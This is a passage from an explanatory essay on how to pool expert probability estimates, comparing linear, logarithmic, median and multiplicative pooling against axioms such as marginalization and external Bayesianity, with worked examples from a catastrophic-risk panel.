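The best estimate for the three specialists depends on why they disagree. If each has found a real danger that the others have never looked into, the 0.01% figures are little more than guesses, and the best estimate is about 1% for each cause, or 3% in all. If specialists exaggerate whatever they study and outsiders see it more clearly, 0.03% is closer. The linear pool gives 1.02% in both cases. It also gives 1.02% in a third, different case, where three people agree on that total because they all fear the same thing.

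Lindley's argument is a convincing objection to treating marginalization as a law of rationality, but it is a much weaker defence of the logarithmic pool. A decision-maker who learned the breakdown and updated on it properly would sometimes raise the estimate and sometimes lower it, and the change expected beforehand would be zero. When the organisers split only the catastrophe, the logarithmic pool can't rise, so its change can't in general be a proper response to the new information. Mennen's point about predictable changes applies here as well. Lindley's argument supports modelling what each specialist knows and how they err, which none of the three rules does.

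### Events that nobody thinks about directly

Another objection is that eventwise independence applies to every definable event, including artificial ones. Dietrich and List question why the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on the experts' probabilities for that combination, when their views on snow and on wind are available separately. Most people would work out the combined figure from its parts, so it seems odd to forbid the panel from doing so.

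Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, develop an alternative in which the panel chooses certain basic events as premises and pools each one using only the experts' probabilities for it. The panel then works out the probabilities of compound events, and may use anything relevant, including the experts' views on how the premises are correlated. They add that agreement on a compound event can be spurious, because people may reach the same figure for incompatible reasons, as the specialists did with 1.02%.

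Even under this weaker requirement, if the premises have certain logical connections with one another and the panel must also preserve agreement, the rule for the premises has to be a weighted average, with the same weights for each premise. No purely formal test determines which events are basic. Dietrich and List accept that the choice may depend on context and be open to dispute, so an agenda-setter who can't gain by adding events might still gain by choosing the premises.

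Requiring each specialist's weight to be the same for every event prevents the panel from trusting each specialist most on the subject they know best. Suppose instead that each specialist gets a weight of 0.8 on their own cause and 0.1 on each of the others. Every cause then has a pooled risk of 0.80%, and the causes add up to 2.4%. But each specialist gives a total of 1.02%, so any weighted average of the totals is also 1.02%. Dietrich and List point out that weights which vary by event can break additivity in this way. The organisers could accept 2.4% and ignore the specialists' own totals, which may well be sensible if the specialists know little outside their fields. But the pooled total would then depend on how each specialist divided their own total among the causes, which violates eventwise independence.

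### Losing independence

The last objection concerns events that every expert considers independent. Suppose a catastrophe requires both an attempted attack and a failure of the defences, and two experts agree that these are independent. One gives the attack a probability of 10% and the failure 0.1%, and the other gives the reverse, so both put the catastrophe at 0.01%.

The linear pool is 5.05% for the attack, 5.05% for the failure and 0.01% for both together. If the two were independent, the joint figure would be 5.05% of 5.05%, or 0.26%. The pool therefore implies that an attack and a failure of the defences are much less likely to occur together than if they were independent, which neither expert believes. An analyst who pooled each step linearly and then multiplied, reasonably relying on the experts' view that the steps were independent, would overstate the risk they agreed on by a factor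 of about 25. The linear pool is safe to use when the organisers break a catastrophe into alternative causes and add their probabilities, but not when they break it into successive steps and multiply.

The logarithmic pool preserves independence in this example. It gives about 1.04% for each step and 0.011% for both, exactly as independence requires, because it multiplies the experts' joint probabilities, each of which is already a product. But if the organisers also divide the catastrophe into two types, and one expert thinks 99% of such catastrophes would be of the first type while the other thinks only 1% would, the joint figure drops to about a fifth of what independence implies. Dietrich and List report that no linear or logarithmic pool preserves independence in every case unless it gives all the weight to one person. Lehrer and Wagner prove that, with three or more outcomes, the only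 rules that meet the two axioms of the characterisation theorem and also preserve independence are those that copy a single expert.

How bad this is depends on where the independence comes from. In 1977 the philosopher Robert Laddaga called it a serious defect of averaging, because people usually have prior theoretical reasons for treating events as independent. Lehrer and Wagner replied with the example of a horse race. Someone who gives horses a, b and c chances of 1/9, 2/9 and 4/9 makes "a or b wins" independent of "b or c wins", since 3/9 times 6/9 is 2/9. The bettor has probably never noticed this and wouldn't care if pooling changed it. Lehrer and Wagner concede that independence matters in other settings, such as repeated trials, and that averaging can produce puzzling results there. Dietrich and List similarly would preserve only the independence that reflects how events cause one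 another.

Elkin and Pettigrew take the loss more seriously. They cite an argument by Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli that a group whose pool fails to preserve independence will accept a set of bets on which it is certain to lose. But the linear pool is a coherent set of probabilities, so a group that bet on those probabilities alone would not accept such a set. The group becomes vulnerable when it takes its single-event probabilities from the pool and still treats the events as independent. An analyst who multiplies averaged steps makes the same mistake. The remedy is for each expert to multiply their own steps before the group pools the products, which in the example gives 0.01% under all three rules.

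## Does it matter whether evidence arrives before or after pooling?

The order matters for the linear pool but not for the logarithmic pool, although for a rare event the difference is usually small. Suppose a new test result comes in after the organisers have pooled the five experts' answers. They can update the pooled figure, or ask each expert to revise and then pool again. *External Bayesianity* requires both routes to give the same answer whenever the experts agree on the likelihood ratio of the evidence, even if they disagree about the probability of the catastrophe.

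The statistician Albert Madansky proposed this requirement in a 1964 RAND memorandum, *Externally Bayesian Groups*. His axiom is that the group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a Bayesian, someone who revises probabilities by Bayes' rule.

The logarithmic pool passes because a shared likelihood ratio $L$ adds the same constant, $\ln L$, to everyone's log-odds. If expert $i$ starts with log-odds $\ell_i$ and has weight $w_i$, updating first and then pooling gives

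$$\sum_i w_i(\ell_i + \ln L) = \sum_i w_i \ell_i + \ln L \sum_i w_i = \sum_i w_i \ell_i + \ln L.$$

The right-hand side is the old pool updated on the evidence. The last step requires the weights to sum to one. If they summed to two, pooling would count the same evidence twice. For the five-expert panel, a likelihood ratio of 100 adds 4.61 to the mean log-odds of −6.58, and the pooled probability rises from 0.14% to 12.2% whether the evidence arrives before or after pooling.

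### The linear pool in both orders

The linear pool of the panel is 0.524%, or odds of 0.00527. Updating the pool on the evidence multiplies its odds by 100, to 0.527, which is a probability of 34.5%. If the experts update before pooling, their probabilities become 2.0%, 4.8%, 4.8%, 33.4% and 67.1%, which average 22.4%.

| Likelihood ratio | Linear, pool first | Linear, update first | Logarithmic, either order | Median, either order |
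|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.053% | 0.053% | 0.014% | 0.005% |
| 5 | 2.57% | 2.46% | 0.69% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 34.5% | 22.4% | 12.2% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 84.0% | 52.4% | 58.1% | 33.3% |

With a ratio of 5, the linear pools from the two orders differ by about 4%, while the linear pool is more than three times the logarithmic pool and about ten times the median. The choice of rule therefore matters much more than the order here. The order begins to matter comparably only when the evidence is strong enough that some expert would consider the catastrophe fairly likely. At a ratio of 1,000, the logarithmic pool lies between the linear pools from the two orders.

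If the evidence favours the catastrophe with a likelihood ratio of $L$, and the highest answer on the panel is $p_{\max}$, the two linear results differ by at most a factor of $1 + (L-1)\,p_{\max}$. For a highest answer of 2% and a ratio of 5, that is 1.08. If the evidence counts against the catastrophe, however strongly, the two results stay within about 1% of each other on this panel, because probabilities and odds are nearly equal when both are small.

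Evidence always has more effect when it arrives after pooling. Compared with pooling last, pooling first gives a higher probability when the evidence is alarming and a lower one when it is reassuring.

### Where the extra 12 points come from

The gap between 22.4% and 34.5% comes from the weights. The panel's linear pool can be read as a mixture in which each expert has a one-in-five chance of being the one who is right. Evidence about the catastrophe is then also evidence about which expert is right, because experts who thought the catastrophe more likely also thought its warning signs more likely.

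Suppose the test result has a 50% chance of appearing if the catastrophe is coming and a 0.5% chance if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 100. Each expert's probability of seeing the result follows from their probability of the catastrophe. For E, who gives the catastrophe a 2% probability, it is 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 1.49%.

| Expert | Probability of the result, beforehand | Weight afterwards | Probability of the catastrophe, afterwards |
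|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51% | 13% | 2.0% |
| B | 0.52% | 14% | 4.8% |
| C | 0.52% | 14% | 4.8% |
| D | 0.75% | 20% | 33.4% |
| E | 1.49% | 39% | 67.1% |

Bayes' rule multiplies each expert's old weight by the probability that the expert gave to the result, then rescales the weights to sum to one. E gave the result almost three times the probability that A did, so E's weight nearly doubles. Averaging the last column with the new weights gives 34.5%, the same as pooling first. Updating the pool includes this reweighting automatically, but updating each expert and then averaging with the old weights of one fifth leaves it out. With a likelihood ratio of 5, E's weight would rise only from 20% to 21%, so the order would hardly matter.

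### Is the logarithmic pool the only rule that passes?

Genest (1984) proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, logarithmic pooling is the only externally Bayesian formula. Faria and Smith (1997) set out these conditions in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*. The quantity must be continuous, as the size of an economic loss roughly is. The pooled density at any value may depend only on the experts' densities at that value, apart from the final normalisation. The same formula must also apply at every value.

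Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, described all the rules that give the same result whether evidence arrives before or after pooling. If the formula may vary from one value to another, the pool can include an arbitrary fixed function, multiplied in alongside the experts' opinions, and some weights can be negative as long as they all sum to one. This result applies only when the set of possibilities can be divided into at least four non-negligible parts. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, restate the result for continuous quantities, where also requiring unanimity removes the fixed function and leaves the ordinary logarithmic pool.

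The side conditions in these theorems are not especially attractive in themselves, which weakens the case for the logarithmic pool. Faria and Smith call the condition on densities strong and rather arbitrary. Dietrich and List point out that external Bayesianity and unanimity alone also allow pools whose weights depend on the experts' opinions, as long as the weights don't change when the experts all update on shared evidence. They conclude that the logarithmic pool still lacks a fully compelling axiomatic case.

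The axiom also extends to evidence that makes an event more likely without settling it, such as a garbled message that suggests a laboratory breach. *Jeffrey conditioning*, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, handles such evidence by giving the breach a new probability while keeping all probabilities conditional on a breach, or on no breach, the same. Wagner (2009), in *Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity*, proved that, for discrete distributions, a pooling rule is externally Bayesian exactly when it gives the same answer whether this revision is made before or after pooling, provided the revision is expressed as ratios of new odds to old odds.

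The proviso is needed because experts who end at the same new probability may have learned very different amounts. If one expert moves from 10% to 70% on the breach and another from 50% to 70%, the first has multiplied the odds by 21 and the second by about 2.3, so they must have interpreted the message differently.

### The median

The median of an odd-sized panel also passes the test for a single yes-or-no event. A shared likelihood ratio $L$ adds $\ln L$ to every expert's log-odds, so their order doesn't change and the median log-odds also rise by $\ln L$. After a ratio of 100, the panel's median of 0.05% becomes 4.8%, whether the update comes before or after pooling. The median gives all the weight to the middle expert, and shared evidence never changes who that is, so this is an instance of the weights that Dietrich and List allow.

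With an even number of experts, whether the order matters for the median depends on how the organisers average the two middle answers. It doesn't matter if they average the log-odds, but it does if they average the probabilities, for the same reason that it matters in a linear pool of two experts.

The argument fails when there are more than two outcomes, because evidence can then change the order of the experts' probabilities. Suppose an outbreak has three possible causes and three experts give these probabilities.

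| | Accident | Natural | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Second expert | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Third expert | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Median | 20% | 60% | 10% |

Genetic analysis then rules out a natural origin. If the organisers have already pooled, their probabilities for an accident and an attack are in the ratio 20 to 10, which makes an accident 67% likely. If the experts update first, their probabilities for an accident become 50%, 25% and 75%, with a median of 50%. The second expert gave the middle probability for an accident before the update but now gives the lowest, because ruling out a natural origin, which the first expert had thought most likely, raised the first expert's probability for an accident to 50%.

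Some of the usual repairs make the order matter even for the logarithmic pool. Suppose A answers zero and the organisers replace it with a floor of 0.01%. Pooling first and then applying a likelihood ratio of 100 gives 10.8%. But if the experts update first, A's zero stays at zero, the organisers again replace it with 0.01%, and the result is 4.6%. Trimming a fixed number of experts from each end avoids this problem on a yes-or-no question, because the evidence doesn't change the experts' ranking.

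### No rule keeps both axioms

Koliander and colleagues prove that, with many outcomes, any pooling rule that has both external Bayesianity and eventwise independence (which is equivalent to marginalization) copies a single expert, so a panel that wants to combine its experts' views has to give up one of these properties. For a single yes-or-no question, the logarithmic pool and the median of an odd number of experts have both.

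Koliander and colleagues observe that a pooling rule that satisfies many axioms isn't necessarily useful, so counting axioms doesn't settle which rule to choose. Copying one expert satisfies ten of the twelve axioms they examine, more than either the linear or the logarithmic pool.

### A fault in the rule or in the axiom?

Dietrich, in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, calls the failure "a death penalty for the averaging rule", at least for anyone who accepts that a group should revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A group that doesn't will accept a series of bets on which it is certain to lose. Dietrich and List note that someone who controls a piece of evidence could also manipulate the result by choosing when to disclose it. A campaigner holding the test result with a ratio of 100 would release it after the panel had pooled, to get a figure of 34.5%, while a developer would rather release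 it before, to get 22.4%. Faria and Smith cite a similar point made by Howard Raiffa in 1968, that experts might try to gain influence by insisting that the group count their opinions before an experiment's outcome is known. They also credit Genest with a practical advantage of the axiom, that the members of an externally Bayesian group need not meet again when data arrive.

One reply is that Bayes' rule does not require fixed weights. If the organisers change the weights as in the table above, the linear pool gives 34.5% in either order, and the bets and timing games are no longer possible. On this view, the fault lies in an axiom under which the two orders must agree even though the weights stay fixed.

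The same complaint applies to the logarithmic pool, which passes the test by keeping its weights fixed, whatever the evidence shows about the experts. After a result to which E gave three times the probability that A did, E's weight is still one fifth. According to Faria and Smith, Dennis Lindley objected in 1985 that it is perverse to fix the weights in advance, since evidence that shows who forecasts better ought to change them. Faria and Smith propose a weaker form of external Bayesianity, which applies only to evidence that doesn't change the group's agreed view of which variables influence which. This lets an expert have different weights for different variables, and those weights can depend on past data.

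Updating the weights also has drawbacks. Suppose two forecasters have equally good records over a hundred questions, and one gives 80% and the other 20% to an event that then happens. After that single question, Bayes' rule changes their weights from 50% each to 80% and 20%. This change is correct if the weights are the probabilities that each forecaster has the one true model, and an equally strong result in the other forecaster's favour would reverse it. It looks absurd if the weights summarise a long record, which one more question should barely affect. Most panels on catastrophic risk use equal weights because the organisers don't know whom to trust, not for either of these reasons.

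The other difficulty is that experts have already updated on years of evidence about AI before any panel begins. If equal weights were right at some earlier date, they are wrong now, and recovering the right ones would take a record of what each expert expected at the time, which usually doesn't exist. Dietrich's framework avoids this problem by assuming that the group's probability depends only on its members' current probabilities, and a logarithmic pool with fixed weights fits that assumption. This difficulty seems a better argument for the axiom than the betting losses, because organisers can't avoid it by keeping careful records from now on.

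A more dismissive response is that a pool is nobody's belief, so it needn't behave like one. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) attributes this view to Lindley and to Genest and Zidek. The view is reasonable for a report that gives one figure and is never revised. But a regulator that keeps a single estimate for years and adjusts it as results come in is treating the pool as a belief, and needs a consistent way to revise it. With the linear pool, the consistent choice is to update the pooled figure with each shared result. For a rare event and modest evidence, updating each expert's probability before pooling would give almost the same answer.

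### Evidence that only some experts have

External Bayesianity covers evidence that everyone receives. Dietrich classifies evidence more finely, by who learns it (all the members, exactly one, or any subgroup) and by whether it is an event to which the group has assigned a probability. A panel that has pooled probabilities only for "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" has no pooled probability for a particular test result, or for most of the other evidence it learns. The combinations give six types of group Bayesianism, each of which requires the pool to follow Bayes' rule for one kind of evidence.

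| Who learns the evidence | Evidence on the group's list of events | Evidence outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| All members | Weighted geometric, at least one positive weight | Weighted geometric, weights sum to one |
| Exactly one member | Weighted geometric, all weights positive | Multiplicative, every weight equal to one |
| Any subgroup | Weighted geometric, all weights positive | No rule works |

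These results assume that there are more than two possible outcomes and that no expert rules out at least one particular outcome. Most of them also assume that the pooled distribution changes smoothly with the experts' opinions and is uniform when every expert's distribution is uniform. The table does not include ordinary averaging.

When evidence only rules outcomes out, logarithmic pooling gives the same result whether the evidence arrives before or after pooling, even if the experts' positive weights don't sum to one. Such evidence multiplies each probability by one or zero before rescaling, and raising either number to a positive power leaves it unchanged. A graded likelihood ratio such as 100 changes when raised to any power other than one, so the weights must sum to one for the order not to matter.

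Madansky's axiom corresponds to the top right cell, which holds the logarithmic pool. Dietrich also lets evidence exclude some outcomes completely, which the older framework did not. This closes the loophole that allowed weights to vary with opinions.

The two cells below it show the drawback of that choice. If only A sees the result with a likelihood ratio of 100, the equal-weight logarithmic pool multiplies the panel's odds by the fifth root of 100, or about 2.5. To use A's evidence in full, the group would have to multiply them by 100. The *multiplicative pool* does this, because it multiplies the experts' odds together without taking a root. But if all five experts had seen the same result, the multiplicative pool would count it five times. No fixed rule handles both cases, because the group can't tell from the experts' probabilities which of them have seen the same thing.

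If each of the five experts privately finds a different piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, their ratios match, but the group has five pieces of evidence. Dietrich and List argue that external Bayesianity is not compelling in this case. If the five pieces are independent given whether the catastrophe will happen, their combined ratio is 3 to the fifth power, or 243. Updating the panel's logarithmic pool of 0.14% by that ratio gives 25%, whereas updating the experts separately and pooling again gives 0.41%. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) likewise treats the axiom as inapplicable when statisticians combine models fitted to distinct data.

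### Experts who read the same trial differently

Experts can also see the same result and disagree about what it means. Suppose a randomised trial finds that help from a language model makes novices much better at laboratory work. An expert who thinks lack of skill is the main obstacle for attackers will take this as strong evidence of a coming catastrophe. Another may think the real obstacle is obtaining materials, or that few people want to attempt such an attack, and will barely revise their estimate. A third may doubt that supervised exercises resemble what an attacker would have to do. These experts share no likelihood ratio that could be used to update the pooled figure, so external Bayesianity does not apply.

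In the invented panel, suppose two experts read the trial as a likelihood ratio of 10 and the other three think it irrelevant.

| Who reads the trial as a ratio of 10 | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.52% | 0.14% | 0.05% |
| A and B | 0.65% | 0.35% | 0.50% |
| D and E | 4.4% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Everyone | 4.6% | 1.4% | 0.50% |

The logarithmic pool rises by a factor of 2.5 whichever two experts are impressed by the trial. Koliander and colleagues call this property *generalized Bayesianity*. The pool changes as if it had been updated on a single likelihood ratio, here the geometric mean of the experts' five, which doesn't depend on anyone's starting probability. The linear pool rises eightfold if the two most worried experts are impressed, but only by a quarter if A and B are. The median doesn't move in the first case and rises tenfold in the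 second.

Which of these responses is right depends on whose reading of the trial is correct, and it would be better to find that out than to average five readings. Organisers could ask each expert for a likelihood ratio as well as a revised probability, which would show whether the experts disagree about the trial or only about the risk they assumed before it.

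## If all the experts agree, should the pool agree with them?

If the experts all reached the same probability from the same evidence, the pool should equal that probability. If each has different evidence, the best combined probability can be much higher or lower than the one they agree on.

### Two kinds of agreement

Elkin and Pettigrew distinguish two forms of unanimity: *global* unanimity applies only when the experts hold the same probabilities for every event, while *local* unanimity applies whenever they agree on a single event, whatever they think about the rest. A rule that satisfies the local form also satisfies the global one.

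The linear pool satisfies both the global and local forms, because the average of identical numbers is that number. The logarithmic pool satisfies the global form. It also satisfies the local form on a yes-or-no question, but can violate it when there are three or more outcomes, as it did for the three specialists who agreed on 1.02%.

Taking the median separately for each event preserves both global and local unanimity, but the medians may not add up to 100%. In the example of three experts and three events from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, they add up to only 75%. Normalising the medians fixes the total and preserves global unanimity but not local unanimity, so the three specialists' pooled probability is still 0.03% rather than the 1.02% they agreed on.

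Elkin and Pettigrew also discuss a stronger requirement, *boundedness*, under which the pool must lie between the lowest and highest answers. All three rules satisfy it for a yes-or-no event. In favour of boundedness, they cite Soll and Larrick (2009), who found that a group's answers often fall on both sides of the truth. An example from the philosopher David Christensen counts against it. A doctor is 97% confident about the right dose of a drug, and an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident of the same dose. Hearing this should presumably make the first doctor more confident, but a pool that satisfies boundedness cannot exceed 97%.

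### When agreement is extra evidence

Dietrich and List defend unanimity for experts who share all their information, as they might after a thorough discussion. If those experts also interpret the information the same way, the group has no reason to hold a different view. The defence fails when the experts have private information, because the group then knows more than any one member.

Suppose two experts both start at 50%, see independent evidence against an event, and both move to 25%. Their odds fell from 1:1 to 1:3, so each piece of evidence divided the odds by three. Someone who had seen both pieces would divide the odds by nine to get 1:9, or 10%. All three pooling rules return 25%, which reflects only half of the evidence.

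The same two answers can also justify a higher pooled probability. If the experts had started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, each would have needed evidence *for* the event, with a likelihood ratio of 3, to reach 25%. Together, the two pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by nine and raise the probability to 50%. So two answers of 25% can support a pooled probability of 10%, 25% or 50%, depending on where the experts started and whether their evidence overlaps.

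*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives both versions of this example. One reader objected that the starting point may not matter. Two experts might each draw a large sample from the same urn, find that a quarter of the balls are black, and conclude that the next ball has a 25% chance of being black. Combining their answers into 10% would be wrong. Mennen replied that these experts don't have independent evidence, since each could predict that the other would find about the same proportion. Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the experts' evidence is independent once we know whether the event will happen.

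### Multiplicative pooling

The multiplicative pool carries out this calculation for any number of experts. If $o_0$ is the odds they all started from and $o_1, \dots, o_n$ are their odds now, then

$$\frac{p_{\text{mult}}}{1-p_{\text{mult}}} = o_0 \times \frac{o_1}{o_0} \times \dots \times \frac{o_n}{o_0}.$$

Each fraction is the likelihood ratio of one expert's private evidence. We divide by $o_0$ because every expert's odds already include the prior, so multiplying the odds alone would count it $n$ times.

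Dietrich and List prove that multiplicative pools are the only rules that satisfy *individualwise Bayesianity*. This axiom requires the same result whether one expert learns something privately before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. A logarithmic pool with equal weights fails this requirement because it dilutes private evidence.

Even for a single yes-or-no event, no pooling rule can both return the experts' shared probability whenever they agree and take full account of the evidence each holds privately. Suppose five experts agree, and each then privately finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. They still agree afterwards, so the first requirement means the pooled odds can only triple, although the combined likelihood ratio is 3^5, or 243. A committee therefore has to decide how much of its members' evidence is shared before it can choose a rule.

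The multiplicative pool also needs a known prior, and for rare events the result is extremely sensitive to the prior. The table applies the formula to five experts who all say 0.1% and to the five-expert panel.

| Prior that everyone started from | Five experts who all say 0.1% | The five-expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 trillion | 1 in 200 trillion |
| 1% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million |
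| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.51% |
| 0.01% | 91% | 98% |

With five experts, lowering the prior odds tenfold raises the pooled odds by a factor of 10,000. Without a relevant track record, people could defend any of the last three priors, so the multiplicative pool can't give the panel a usable figure. If the experts began from different priors, the organisers would need to know all of them. Dietrich and List suggest pooling the priors logarithmically in that case, but they admit this demands a lot of information.

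The table also assumes that the five experts have independent evidence. People who study the same AI models and read the same papers clearly don't. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) shows that a group of dependent experts is worth the same as a smaller or equal number of independent ones. In some cases we can calculate that number exactly, and in others we can only put limits on it.

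### Extremizing

*Extremizing* is a more modest way to allow for private evidence. It takes a pooled probability from any rule and raises its odds to a power $a$ greater than one:

$$\frac{p_{\text{ext}}}{1-p_{\text{ext}}} = \left(\frac{p_{\text{pool}}}{1-p_{\text{pool}}}\right)^{a}.$$

Extremizing multiplies the pooled log-odds by $a$, which moves the probability further from 50%. Like multiplicative pooling, it deliberately breaks unanimity. An exponent of 2 turns an agreed 25% into 10%, the correct answer for the two experts who started at 50%. Extremizing an equal-weight logarithmic pool of $n$ experts with an exponent of $n$ gives the multiplicative pool for a prior of 50%. An exponent between 1 and $n$ can be read as a guess about how many independent experts the panel is equivalent to.

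*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives a reason to make the pooled probability more extreme, whether the pool is linear, logarithmic or median. Sensible forecasters know they have seen only part of the available information, so they give less extreme probabilities. If they have seen different parts, the group has less reason for caution than its members do, but pooling preserves their individual caution. The argument fails if one expert knows everything the others know, because the others then have no evidence to add.

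For a rare event, extremizing always lowers the pooled probability. The next table uses an exponent of 1.5 on the five-expert panel.

| Rule | Ordinary pool | Extremized, exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.52% | 0.038% |
| Logarithmic | 0.14% | 0.0052% |
| Median | 0.05% | 0.0011% |

The extremized logarithmic pool is about 1 in 19,000, roughly a quarter of the lowest probability any expert gave. The linear pool is now more than seven times the logarithmic pool, up from just under four times.

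Organisers need data to set the exponent, usually a large set of past questions with known answers. Such questions seldom concern events as rare as a catastrophe, and an exponent that makes a small correction to ordinary forecasts can make a huge one to very small probabilities. An exponent of 1.5 changes 30% to 22%, but it divides a probability of 1 in 1,000 by about 32 and one of 1 in a million by 1,000. *Two Reasons* also finds that the mean and the median need different amounts of correction, so organisers can't simply reuse an exponent fitted for one rule with another.

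The choice of 50% as the neutral point is doubtful too. An expert who says 0.5% about something that most people put at 0.01% has probably seen alarming evidence, yet extremizing moves that answer closer to zero. The *generalized multiplicative pool* of Koliander and colleagues can avoid this by moving the pool away from a stated prior instead of from 50%. With an exponent of 1.5 and a prior of 0.01%, the panel's logarithmic pool rises from 0.14% to 0.51%. With a prior of 1%, it falls to 0.05%. But this version needs both a prior and an exponent.

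### Genest's conflict theorem

In 1984, Genest proved that a rule with both marginalization and external Bayesianity must always copy the same single expert, and called this a "generally unacceptable consensus". The theorem assumes that there are at least three possible outcomes, that the rule returns a proper set of probabilities whatever positive probabilities the experts hold, and that it gives the same answer whether each piece of shared evidence is applied before or after pooling.

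If the rule also satisfies unanimity, the result follows from two others. A rule with marginalization and unanimity has to be a linear pool. Madansky showed that a linear pool of two experts gives the same answer in both orders only if the experts gave the evidence the same probability beforehand, if they agree on the probability of the event once they have the evidence, or if one of them has all the weight. Since experts can disagree on both probabilities, a rule that works for every panel has to give one expert all the weight.

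Koliander and colleagues show that the conclusion holds for continuous quantities even without assuming unanimity. If marginalization were the only requirement, the organisers could mix a fixed distribution of their own into the average. But that distribution wouldn't change when the experts updated, so pooling before updating would still give a different answer from pooling after.

The difficulty arises because merging outcomes adds their probabilities, while updating on evidence multiplies them. Weighted averages are compatible with addition, and weighted geometric means with multiplication. A formula can be both a weighted average and a weighted geometric mean for every possible panel only if it uses one expert's probability and ignores the others.

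Replacing external Bayesianity with generalized Bayesianity, which lets the experts read the evidence differently, doesn't help. Koliander and colleagues show that a rule with both this property and marginalization must return either one expert's distribution or a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on what any expert says. If the organisers treat the experts equally, only the fixed distribution is left.

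Copying one person's probability is sometimes reasonable. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of an intelligence chief who sees every report, while each officer sees only some. If they all began with the same prior, the group can adopt the chief's probability. Few panels on catastrophic risk have a member who has seen all the evidence the others have.

### Which axiom to give up

Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, present this as a choice among four properties that no pooling rule can combine: unanimity, marginalization, external Bayesianity and not copying a single expert. They also discuss a similar result for independence, which applies to rules where the ratio between two pooled probabilities depends only on the experts' opinions about those two outcomes. With five or more outcomes, such a rule can't preserve every independence that the experts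 agree on unless it copies one expert.

*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) argues for giving up marginalization. In its example, Mr. X asks two political science professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and how likely it is that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor takes the extraterrestrial possibility seriously, Mr. X should ignore that professor's opinion on the residence too. If he had heard only their probabilities for the two states, it would have been sensible to weight them equally. Under marginalization with fixed weights, he can't use what he learned from the extraterrestrial question.

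*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) rejects external Bayesianity as unappealing for experts who begin with different priors, and proposes a weaker condition that linear pooling can meet. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a case where the full axiom does seem to matter. Suppose a company is liable for an injury if its board, as a group, thought the injury likely enough. If the board's pooled probability depends on whether the members updated before or after pooling, the company could be liable under one order and not the other, which looks arbitrary.

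Marginalization is more useful to a panel that publishes a breakdown by cause, and external Bayesianity to one that keeps revising a single figure. For a yes-or-no event, where marginalization imposes no constraint, the logarithmic pool satisfies all the axioms in the table below. The table lists the multiplicative pool as failing external Bayesianity, although Elkin and Pettigrew say that it passes. They consider only evidence that rules outcomes out, and *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) confirms that the weights needn't sum to one for such evidence.

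| Rule | Yes-or-no event: unanimity | Yes-or-no event: external Bayesianity | Three or more outcomes: global unanimity | Three or more outcomes: local unanimity | Three or more outcomes: marginalization | Three or more outcomes: external Bayesianity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Logarithmic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Median (normalised) | Yes | Yes, with an odd number of experts | Yes | No | No | No |
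| Multiplicative | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Extremized logarithmic | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Copying one expert | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

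## What must be true of the experts for each rule to be right?

Each rule is right under a different explanation of why the experts disagree. The linear pool is right if exactly one expert is right and nobody knows which. The logarithmic pool is a natural estimate if the experts have much the same evidence and their errors are symmetric in log-odds. The median suits a panel in which most experts are sound but a minority may be wildly wrong.

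### One expert is right

If exactly one expert is right, the probability of the event is the average of the experts' probabilities, each weighted by the chance that the expert who gave it is right. This average is a mixture, and it is the equal-weight linear pool when all the experts are equally likely to be right.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* sets out the conditions for this model. One expert's probabilities must be well calibrated and use all the available information, the others must have nothing useful to add, and the answers must not reveal who the good expert is. The last condition often fails. One reader imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at 1 in 10. The average is 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket well worth buying, even though the tenth person's answer is obviously wrong.

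A reply to the lottery example kept the same ten numbers but changed the question to whether you will catch, within a year, a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine people estimate the chance from the length of the sequence. The tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The outlier is right in this case, but you can't tell it apart from the lottery by the numbers alone.

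If the experts disagree about a constant yearly risk, a mixture of their estimates also gives a different long-run risk from a single yearly figure. A steady 0.52% a year would give a 41% chance of catastrophe within a century. If only one of the five experts is right, the chance is the average of their five figures for the century, which is 28%. It is lower because each year without a catastrophe makes it less likely that E is right.

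### Everyone misreads the same evidence

Suppose instead that the shared evidence supports one particular log-odds, $\ell$, and that each expert reports it with an error:

$$\ell_i = \ell + \varepsilon_i.$$

If the experts' errors in log-odds are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero, the value of $\ell$ that makes the reported answers most probable minimises $\sum_i (\ell_i - \ell)^2$. That value is the mean of the reported log-odds, and converting it back to a probability gives the logarithmic pool. Because the bell curve is symmetric, an expert must be as likely to overstate the odds tenfold as to understate them tenfold.

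Under this model, adding experts improves the estimate because independent errors tend to cancel. With only five experts, though, the estimate is still imprecise. Based on the panel's own spread, a 95% confidence interval around the logarithmic pool of 0.14% runs from about 0.013% to 1.5%, which includes all three pools. Errors that the experts share, perhaps because they all relied on the same flawed study, don't cancel however many experts there are.

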